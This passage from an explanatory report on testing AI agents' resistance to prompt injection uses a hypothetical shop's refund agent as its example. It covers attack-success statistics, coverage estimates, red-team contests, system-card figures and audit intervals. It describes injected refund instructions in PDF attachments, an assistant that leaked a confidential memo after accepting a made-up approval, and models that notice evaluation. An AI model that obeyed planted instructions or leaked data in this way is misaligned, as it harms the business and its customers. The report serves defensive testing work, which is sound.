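*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a set of agent safety tests leaves out. Its tool, SafeAudit, first has a language model list the sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger and how each could go wrong. For the shop, one sequence is to find the customer, choose an order, pay the refund and confirm it. The agent might choose the wrong one of two orders, rely on an out-of-date order status, or fail to check that the payment went through. The model then turns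 each of these into specific test cases with different users, some who give careful instructions and others who tell the agent to sort everything out itself.

To measure what the existing tests miss, Chen and colleagues use a language model to turn each test into a safety rule that would prevent the failure that test exposes. They reduce the rules to a compact set and add them one at a time to the agent's system prompt. Generated cases that are still unsafe after the last rule is added are "uncovered", and the uncovered rate is their share of all generated cases.

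The audit covered three benchmarks in 12 environments, with 500 generated cases for each. With GPT-4o-mini running the agent, the uncovered rate ranged from 12.8% to 78.0%. In the email environment of one benchmark, the rate was 56.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% with GPT-5. So the rate depends heavily on how well the model applies the rules to new cases, and the paper's headline claim that benchmarks leave more than 20% uncovered does not hold for every benchmark and model.

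The rate is also a share of only the cases SafeAudit generated. Nobody knows how many unsafe scenarios exist, so the rate can't be converted into a share of all of them. Most of the simulated users are honest, so the audit complements the shop's 120 cells, which all assume an attacker.

Chen and colleagues count a failure as new only if preventing it requires a rule that the existing tests don't already imply. This definition may be the most useful part of their paper. It is a good way to decide whether two attacks are of the same kind, which matters for estimating what the testers haven't found.

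### Good–Turing: the chance of something new

Suppose the shop's tests have produced 80 successful attacks of 15 kinds, and six of those kinds have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of successes:

6/80 = 7.5%

Of the 80 successes, six would each have been new to someone who had seen only the other 79.

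The estimate comes from work on species, where it gives the chance that the next animal caught belongs to an unrecorded species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to automated software testing, with program behaviours in place of species. Even when no attack has worked, testers can use it by sorting all the agent's responses into kinds, such as refusing or asking for an order number. A first failure would be a new kind of response, so the chance of any new kind is an upper bound on the chance of a failure, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out.

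The 7.5% is a share of successes, not attempts. If the testers made 200 attempts in each of 60 cells, the chance per attempt is 6 in 12,000, or 0.05%. A report should state which figure it gives, because 0.05% sounds far more comforting. Neither figure measures how many kinds remain, since 7.5% could be one fairly common kind or dozens of rare ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) points to Chao's lower bound as a separate estimator for that number.

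Eighty successes are also very few. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good–Turing to study factual errors, gives a guarantee for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than:

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For N = 80 and 95% confidence, the error bound is 58 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 10,000 successes. The bound allows for the worst case and the actual error will usually be smaller, but the 7.5% estimate is still imprecise.

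Good–Turing assumes that the successes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that future successes will come from the same one. An adaptive attacker violates both assumptions. An attacker who repeats whatever works produces many successes of a few kinds and few kinds seen only once, which makes the estimate too low. An attacker who meets a defence also moves on to something else. If the shop fixed all 15 known kinds perfectly, every later success would be of a new kind, so the true figure would be 100%. Böhme found that the estimator worked reasonably well with a testing tool that learns from its earlier inputs, but nobody was changing the program in response to what that tool found.

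Repeated checking can also bias the estimate, because a team that recalculates it every week and stops when it looks low will tend to stop on a lucky week. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. In effect, they bet on each new session that the chance of an unseen failure is already below a threshold, and stop when the winnings are large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. On records of real coding-agent sessions, with 538 categories of failure, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of an unseen failure in the next session was below 10%.

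Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between the distributions of test tasks and real tasks, but only if the team knows what that difference is. The shop might estimate it for ordinary customers from its email logs, but it has no such information about criminals. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound doesn't account for how severe a failure is, so a very rare failure that emptied the shop's bank account would count the same as a rude reply.

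### Capture–recapture: comparing two teams

The other estimate needs two teams that test the same agent separately. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, with 6 in common. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws there are, its 10 imply a total of 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain unseen. With such small numbers, a slight change in the overlap can change the estimate considerably. An overlap of 5 would suggest 24 flaws in total, and an overlap of 8 would suggest 15.

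The calculation assumes that the agent stays the same, that the teams work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that the teams can tell when two findings are the same flaw. Similar tools violate the independence assumption. If the agent has 40 flaws but both teams use tools that can reach only the same 20, they could still find 12 and 10 with 6 in common. The estimate would still be 20, which implies 4 unseen flaws when there are actually 24. Even with different tools, both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Dividing the work reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. If team A tests attachments and team B tests memory, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

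The AutoPI experiment allows a rough check of the formula. The sweep found 31 working techniques and the three rival attackers together found 28, with 25 in common, so the formula gives 31 × 28 / 25, or about 35. The true total is 34, because every technique in the catalogue worked for at least one attacker. This is a favourable case, because AutoPI searches differently from its rivals and the catalogue is finite, but it suggests that a company paying for two teams should choose two that work differently.

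I would use both estimates mainly as reasons to continue testing, because a high figure is good evidence that the team has more to find, while a low one may only mean that the testers keep doing the same thing.

### How a coverage target goes wrong

A team can meet a 90% target without learning much. If the target is a number of tests, the easiest way to meet it is to reword one attack hundreds of times. Counting cells removes that incentive, since all the rewordings belong to one cell. Measuring how different the wording looks protects less well, because attackers can inflate the score by changing case and adding irrelevant opening text, as Damianakis and Psounis note.

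Near-duplicates can still get through if they are mislabeled. A tester might add a line of polite conversation to an open instruction and file the new version under gradual steps. Testers can also mislabel attacks by mistake. When AutoPI asked its model for a particular technique, only 78% of the resulting successes showed it. Damianakis and Psounis therefore had a separate model label each text three times without seeing what its writer had intended, and generally required two of the three labels to agree. The shop can have a second tester do the same for a sample of its attacks.

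Coarse categories are the other easy way to inflate coverage. If the shop merged its five technique families into one, it would have 24 cells instead of 120, and the six-month-old plan to test half of the original cells would look nearly complete. Deleting awkward cells has the same effect.

The team should fix the list of cells before testing starts and always publish the number of cells tested and the total number of cells, with the version of the list. Cells that the team removes or merges should stay in the total until the next version, which should show the old and new totals side by side. The report should also define what counts as a test, name the untested cells by entry point, and give success rates alongside coverage. A dashboard that shows coverage as a percentage should show at least the two counts next to it.

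In its entry, the shop would report that it has tested 60 of the 120 cells in version 1 of its list, with at least 200 attempts per cell since the last relevant change. It has removed no cells from the list, and it has not tested order fields, memory notes or tool descriptions. The highest attack success rate was 3%, for refund instructions hidden in attachments.

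## How many attempts a test needs

The shop's 3% comes from a single PDF, which produced a refund in 6 of 200 attempts. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different count even if the agent hadn't changed. Before acting on the 3%, the shop needs to know how far it could be from the true rate and how likely an attacker is to succeed over several attempts.

### What 6 in 200 establishes

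Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. The Wilson interval works well for rare events. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, its two limits are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 successes in 200 attempts, the limits are 1.4% and 6.4%. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 0.6% to 5.4%, but it is useless when no attack succeeds because the range then has zero width. Extra attempts narrow the range slowly. At the same success rate, 24 successes in 800 attempts would still leave a range of 2.0% to 4.4%.

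The tester should set the number of attempts in advance and complete them all. Someone who stops at the first success has shown that the flaw exists but can't give a useful estimate of how often the attack works.

The interval covers only chance variation in how this version of the agent responds to this PDF. A better-written PDF might produce a very different rate, and more attempts with this one would not reveal it.

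### An attacker who keeps trying

If every try succeeds with probability p, and no try affects another, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this formula to the shop's estimate and to both ends of its interval.

| Tries | If the rate is 1.4% | If it is 3% | If it is 6.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 3% | 6.4% |
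| 10 | 13% | 26% | 48% |
| 50 | 51% | 78% | 96% |
| 100 | 76% | 95% | 99.9% |

Someone who emails the PDF 50 times has about a 78% chance of getting a refund. Even if the true rate is at the bottom of the interval, the chance is at least 50%. Sending 50 emails costs almost nothing, so the shop should assume that a determined thief will probably exploit this flaw.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose all n attempts fail. If the true success rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/n once n is more than a few dozen, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

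By this rule, 300 clean attempts bound the rate at 1%, and the 200 that the shop requires in each cell bound it at 1.5%. Smaller tests give much looser bounds. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark with an open competition between attacking and defending programs, includes a baseline run of 50 contests in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker failed in all 50 contests in three of the scenarios, but the true rate in any of those could still be almost 6%.

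Even at a 1% success rate per try, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once 39% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's overall chance is below 5%, the shop needs about 58 clean attempts for each try the attacker gets, or roughly 2,900 for 50 tries. Doing this in all 120 cells would take about 350,000 attempts. At an assumed five cents each, that costs $17,500, compared with $1,200 for 200 attempts per cell. Limiting the attacker's tries may be cheaper. If the shop can reliably stop someone after five tries, 300 clean attempts per cell are enough, although the same person can open new email accounts.

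In a large table of cells with no recorded failures, some will usually be clean by chance. If 60 cells each had a true failure rate of 1.5% and were tested 200 times, about three would show no failures.

The rule of three also doesn't account for attackers who are more skilled than those in the test. Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 public attempts, for which the rule gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate. He warned that these failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

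### When the tries aren't independent

The repeated-attempt formula gives the wrong answer if the attempts have different chances of success. Suppose the shop's tester had used ten PDFs, 20 times each, and one PDF had produced all six refunds. The overall rate would still be 3%, but that PDF would work 30% of the time and the others might never work. A thief who picked one of the ten at random and sent it 50 times would have about a 10% chance of a refund, not the 78% the formula gives. If the thief knew which PDF worked, the chance would be 83% within five emails.

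Published figures show the same effect. In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports the result. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an Anthropic model of late 2025, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes more recent ones for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below applies the formula to the single-try rate.

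| Target | One try | Repeated tries | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% at 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% at 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |

The formula overestimates every time, most likely because some scenarios break quickly while others don't break however often the attacker tries. Where an attacker can retry, the shop should measure the effect directly by running each scenario, say, 50 times and counting the scenarios that broke at least once.

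Attempts can also affect one another. If the shop's agent saves a false note during the twelfth attempt, the thirteenth may succeed because of it, so the tester has to restore the agent's memory after each attempt. Real attackers can use the agent's refusal to write a better email, but the shop may also block them after several suspicious messages.

If the software always picks the model's most probable next token, 200 identical emails will get nearly identical replies, and the tester will learn little more from them than from one. Changing the surrounding complaint each time gives a better sample of what customers might send.

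### The attacker's effort decides the number

In work from January 2025, CAISI also showed how much the measured success rate depends on the attacks used. Its staff tested an agent built on a then-new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated environments. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated office and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the three other environments.

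The model is long out of date, but the comparison is still instructive because the attacks improved while the agent stayed the same. A confidence interval around the 11% would have been precise but wrong about what a competent attacker could do.

Public competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Only about 3.4% of the attempts, or more than 62,000, got an agent to break its rules, but every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour.

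The organisers then selected 4,700 of the better attacks and reran them on 19 models. With a single query, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten queries most models broke them for close to 100%. The average contest attempt is therefore a poor guide to what someone with a collection of good attacks can do.

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed was a late-2025 successor to this one. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. For all the models, the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

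The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per submission. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so a success rate is ambiguous if its denominator isn't given.

For agents that use tools, the rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts, but it applies only to the 464 people who took part. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so another group could easily have produced a different figure. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A thief writing to the shop would know less, but could keep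 writing for as long as the agent answered.

### What recent system cards report

Schneier's figures come from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which the developer describes the tests it ran on the model. They measure the chance that an injection succeeds within 15 attempts, using a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted both contests.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
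|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic published this comparison of its own model with competitors' models, so independent replication would be welcome. Still, the differences are large, and the previous Opus model was at 5.5%. Schneier concludes that preventing injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

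The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, and nobody knows how closely the 129 resemble the pages that attackers will write.

An attack's success rate can vary greatly with the interface the model uses. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The shop's agent reads email and calls tools, so these figures can't replace its own tests.

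Buyers can't always get comparable figures. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but that it refused malicious requests least often of the models tested as coding and computer-using agents. Both results matter to the shop, because its customers write to the agent directly and also send it files that may contain hidden instructions.

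In November Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The shop's testers should therefore make their emails and order records look as real as possible, because a customer called "Test User 7" may get a different response from a real one.

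### Deciding whether an attack worked

Every success rate depends on what the tester counts as a success. A tester can check the agent's reply, the tool call, or the state of the environment afterwards, and these checks often give different results.

Suppose 9 of the shop's 200 replies promised a refund, but the refund tool ran in only two of those cases and in four others where the reply didn't mention money. Judging by the replies would give a rate of 4.5%, close enough to the actual 3% to seem right, but it would include seven false alarms and miss four of the six refunds.

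Attackers have good reason to cause this kind of mismatch, because a victim who reads a normal reply won't look any further. In most scenarios in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the final reply concealed it. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment check, which gave the published rate of 8.5%. The 16% is the relevant rate for a company that would lose money whether or not the agent concealed the theft.

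The tool call is a better measure than the reply, but it can still mislead. The agent may request a refund that the payment service rejects, or cause harm through a series of calls that each look harmless. For the shop, the most reliable check is whether the fake payment service recorded a payment. The testers should record the tool call as well, because a rejected refund still shows that the attacker controlled the agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on published defences, counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task, whether or not it also completes the user's.

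*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) applies this approach to automated red-teaming services, which write attacks and send them to an agent. If a service finds nothing, its customer can't tell whether the agent is robust or the service is poor. GreyZone, released in November 2026, has 46 attack scenarios in 10 open-source agent applications and can connect to the services Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam.

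Each scenario specifies the application's starting state, the security policy, the attacker's objective and what the attacker can access. It also has an oracle, a program that checks the application's records for the violation without relying on the service's own verdict. In one scenario, set in an online shop, the attacker tries to cause an unauthorised refund by planting text in an invoice or note. The oracle checks for payments marked as refunded during a task that didn't authorise a refund.

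Zhou and colleagues have so far reported only two runs, both with Promptfoo. In the first, Promptfoo posed as a colleague and asked a coding agent for a secret key in ten messages, without success. In the second, it tried to get an office assistant to pass on a confidential memo held by another agent. The assistant refused at first, accepted a made-up approval in the fourth message, and obtained and published the memo after the fifth. A tester who allowed only three messages per attempt would have recorded the assistant as resistant.

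Two runs are too few to show how good Promptfoo is, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If an attack is run once and fails, the upper 95% confidence bound on its success rate is still 95%. For now, GreyZone's design is more useful to the shop than its results. The most useful parts are the separate oracle and the rule not to count a run that breaks down as a successful defence.

### Automated attackers also vary from run to run

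An automated attacker is usually a language model, so it may break into a system on one attempt and fail on the next, even when nothing has changed. Erdem (2026) measured this variation in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* The target was an ordinary server with three deliberately weak services and no AI agent. Four models attacked it 100 times each with the same instructions.

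| Attacking model | Broke into all three services | Broke into none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 21 |

A single run with the Qwen model could have led a tester to almost any conclusion about the server. A set of three runs would have included no complete break-in about 42% of the time. Erdem notes that earlier studies of AI attackers typically reported one to ten runs per model. Even with 100 runs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

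These models were already old when Erdem published in May 2026, and current ones are much more capable, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's attackers. The comparison between models is also imperfect because Claude ran with a setting that makes output more random. The study's main lesson doesn't depend on these models, since software still picks tokens partly at random.

Erdem's first draft wrongly reported that Claude had often refused to attack. A check of the full logs showed that all 91 apparent refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which had cut short 39 of the 100 runs. This could easily happen in the shop's tests too. If 39 of 200 emails never reached the model, the tester has only 161 valid attempts, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from 1.5% to 1.9%.

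### People, automated attackers and fixed suites

The shop can get its attacks from a stored set, from a program that adapts to the agent's responses, or from people.

| Method | What it finds best | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Known attacks that still work, and changes between versions | Least, since someone has already written the attacks | Misses new attacks and any tailored to the agent |
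| Automated attacker | Variants that suit this particular agent | Fees for two models, plus the work of connecting it to each entry point | Tends to repeat a few techniques, and varies between runs |
| Human testers | New techniques, and attacks that rely on knowing the business | Most per attempt | Slow, hard to repeat, and dependent on who takes part |

A fixed suite of attacks can be almost useless for testing a strong model if the attacks were developed against a weak one. In reruns after the late-2025 contest, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released publicly had all failed to transfer to any closed model. A company that tested a closed model with only these attacks could easily get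 a perfect score without learning how well the model resists stronger ones.

An attack that succeeded in a contest isn't necessarily reliable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran winning attacks on the models those attacks had beaten, many failed. Before adding an attack to a fixed suite, a tester should run it enough times to know its normal success rate. Otherwise, a later failure will look like an improvement in the agent.

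*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual testing as slow, expensive and inconsistent, and automated testing as faster and easier to scale. It also warns that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible in the next. But consistency is useful only if the attacks are good. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that human contests are particularly useful against models that already resist the known attacks.

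Contests look cheap. The prizes in the late-2025 contest came to $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt, not counting the cost of running the platform and the models or the time of everyone who won nothing. A company that hired two specialists for a week would pay far more per attempt. Contests are also starting to cover complete products, and *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bug bounty for injections against agent software in production.

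For most companies, it makes sense to have programs make most of the attempts and people come up with ideas for attacks. The shop could run an automated attacker 300 times in each of the 60 cells where the attacker wants a refund or another customer's data, and 200 times in each of the others. Those 30,000 attempts would cost $1,500 at five cents each, including the attacking model's fees. Its human testers would focus on those 60 cells and on attacks that span several conversations. When they find an attack that works once, they can have the program send it another 200 times to measure how often it works.

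## The testing intervals that standards and regulators ask for

The shop knows how many attempts each test cell needs, but it also has to decide when the results are too old to trust. Published intervals range from one day to three years, largely because they apply to different activities, which makes it hard to copy one.

### Audits, scans and red-team exercises

An audit compares evidence with written criteria. An auditor at the shop might ask for the name of whoever owns the finding and the record of the 200 attempts with the PDF, without sending the agent any emails. A scan is a program that sends the agent a prepared or generated set of attacks, and the shop could run a small one every night. In a red-team exercise, people pursue a goal, such as getting money out of the shop, and change their methods as they learn, so it takes days or weeks.

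The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, tells auditors of AI applications to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists, and to check that an independent audit takes place at least every 12 months. An agent could pass such an audit even if its last test was many months old.

People also use the term "red teaming" loosely. Microsoft's advice on recurring red teaming is mostly about automated scans, which it recommends running quarterly on high-risk agents. AWS recommends automated scans on every deployment and treats human-led exercises separately. A vendor that claims to red team its agent every quarter may therefore mean only that it ran automated scans four times last year.

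### Who asks for what

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a startup that certifies agents and arranges insurance for them. The standard's July 2026 text accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

*Portal Walkthrough* (January 2026) is part of FSI-AgentGov, an open playbook for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's tools. It is hosted under a GitHub account called "judeper", with no organisation named as its maintainer, so it is not an industry standard. HITRUST, which began in American health care, certifies organisations' security. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) covers cloud services that US federal agencies use.

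The table also includes three sets of rules for software in general: NIST's catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53), the payment card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS), and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for financial firms. The last two rows apply to companies that develop AI models.

| Source | Who it applies to | Activity | Interval | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
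| AIUC (AIUC-1) | Vendors that want its certificate | Technical tests, plus an audit | Tests at least every 3 months, audit yearly | Voluntary certificate |
| Microsoft | Organisations that run agents | Mostly automated scans | 3 months for high-risk agents, 6 for others, and after significant changes | Advice |
| AWS | Organisations that run agents | Automated scans | Each deployment, and on a schedule | Advice |
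| AWS | Organisations that run agents | Human-led exercises | Depends on risk, with no number | Advice |
| *Portal Walkthrough* | Financial firms | Red-team tests | Yearly, quarterly or monthly, by tier | Advice |
| HITRUST | Organisations that use its framework | Security assessments, such as red teaming | Before new models or major infrastructure changes, then at least yearly | Voluntary framework |
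| Cloud Security Alliance | Organisations that use its framework | Independent audit | At least yearly | Voluntary framework |
| FedRAMP | Certified cloud providers | Any method of finding vulnerabilities | 1 day to 6 months | "Should", within a mandatory programme |
| NIST SP 800-53, control CA-8 | US federal systems, and others that adopt it | Penetration test | The organisation chooses | Binding on high-impact federal systems |
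| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle card data | Scans and penetration tests | Scans every 3 months, penetration tests yearly and after significant changes | Contract |
| DORA | Financial firms that EU supervisors select | Threat-led penetration test | At least every 3 years | Law |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models | Evaluations and an updated report | Evaluations during development, report at least every 6 months, with exceptions | Voluntary code |
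| Illinois SB 315 | Model developers | Audit | Yearly from 2028 | State legislation |

PCI DSS may be the only entry that binds the shop, and only if the agent or its refund tool connects to systems that handle card data.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 comes closest to a rule for an agent like the shop's. Under five of its requirements, a company must appoint "expert third parties" to test the agent at least every three months. The tests cover harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations and tool calls. In the tool-call test, the tester tries to cause unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and push the agent into decisions outside its job. AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund.

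Prompt injection comes under B001, a separate requirement for an adversarial testing programme. B001 itself sets no interval, but one of the controls beneath it specifies "at least quarterly". The control's examples include structured red teaming, prompt injection assessments and simulated malicious tool calls.

AIUC-1 also requires a company to run internal tests before it deploys any change that needs formal review, but the company decides which changes need that review. If the shop left edits to the returns policy off its list, one could go untested for three months.

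An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the vendor keeps up the quarterly tests, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a certified maker of customer-service agents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC has published no remediation procedure or grace period for failed tests, and advises companies to ask their auditor about this before they start.

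Mindgard, which sells agent testing itself, says the library behind these tests has more than 5,000 scenarios. It points out that many are versions of the same attack, so the total doesn't show how well the tests fit a particular agent's tools and permissions. A buyer would learn more from a list of tested cells.

### The dispute over AIUC's incentives

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser objects that one company, AIUC, writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Outside auditors collect evidence and write reports, but AIUC accredits them and the vendor chooses among them. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites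 the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC's structure creates a conflict of interest at every step.

Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says that AIUC's team also helps the client close gaps in its policies and technical set-up before the tests. AIUC may then be testing the results of its own advice, which seems to me a more direct conflict of interest than the insurance.

AIUC cofounder Rajiv Dattani responded to the criticism in *The Trust Gap in AI*, an episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded. He agreed that the company had held all these roles at launch, and said that applying the standard had shown AIUC which parts were unclear and which risks were missing. AIUC has since opened the audits to other firms, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of operational controls. AIUC still runs the technical tests itself because, Dattani said, it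 is very hard to know whether someone else has run them rigorously. He said AIUC was working on that problem too.

Dattani argues that AIUC has "every incentive in the world to hold the bar high". Insurers pay for its certification data, so its revenue depends partly on how well it prices the policies. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, argued more broadly to Fortune (2025) that insurance rewards companies for reducing risk and that insurers can insist on particular precautions.

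This is only a partial answer because, as Mindgard explains, AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies for a licensed carrier, which pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, which may depend partly on losses. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also favours insurance over auditors that developers choose, because insurers put their own capital behind their judgments. AIUC has much less at stake. A lenient test would bring in certification fees and premiums immediately, while the resulting claims might take years to arrive.

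Zeltser cites no case of AIUC passing an agent that should have failed, and he still considers a report useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. AIUC has warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If the shop rents its agent from a certified vendor, it should ask which tools, model version and data flows the certificate covers. It should also ask for the latest quarterly results because, as Zeltser notes, the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

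### FedRAMP's intervals depend on drift

FedRAMP asks providers to run more frequent checks on the parts of a system that are likely to drift from their intended state, so no single interval applies to the whole system. The intervals also depend on the provider's certification class and are shortest for Class D.

| Class | Parts likely to drift | Other parts | Samples of similar machine-based parts |
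|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 6 months | 14 days |
| B | 1 month | 6 months | 7 days |
| C | 14 days | 1 month | 3 days |
| D | 7 days | 1 month | 1 day |

Under the last column, a provider with hundreds of near-identical servers can check a few of them frequently. Providers can adopt the rules early, from 4 July 2026. From 7 December 2026 they need to follow them to obtain or keep a certification, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

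Every interval in the table is a recommendation (a "should"). FedRAMP uses "must" only for the general duty to find vulnerabilities systematically and promptly, and for some checks that things are working as documented. These checks don't require anyone to attack the system. A Class C provider must run them on machine-based parts every three days under 20x, the newer certification route, or every month under Rev5, the older one. Parts that aren't machine-based, such as written procedures, need a check every three months.

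Detection can mean a scan, a penetration test, a bug bounty, threat intelligence or supply-chain monitoring. FedRAMP deliberately defines vulnerabilities more broadly than the industry's catalogue of known software flaws, so the shop's attachment finding would almost certainly count as a vulnerability. But the rules don't mention AI agents or prompt injection, so a provider could meet the interval by scanning its servers every seven days with a conventional tool, without ever testing the agent with a hostile PDF.

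FedRAMP also requires providers to treat a failure of the detection process as a vulnerability in its own right. If the shop did the same, a nightly scan that had silently stopped running would become a finding with an owner and a deadline. (FedRAMP sets deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities too, but they are a separate matter from how often to look for them.)

Setting test intervals according to drift suits agents well. The shop's knowledge base and tool descriptions can change at any time, while the code that caps a refund may stay the same for a year. A single interval would be too long for the knowledge base and tool descriptions or needlessly short for the refund code.

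### Rules that treat an agent as ordinary software

The older rules apply to an agent if it is part of a system they already cover. CA-8 lets each organisation set how often it runs penetration tests. A company can therefore comply while testing rarely, so a customer should ask a vendor that follows CA-8 what frequency it set.

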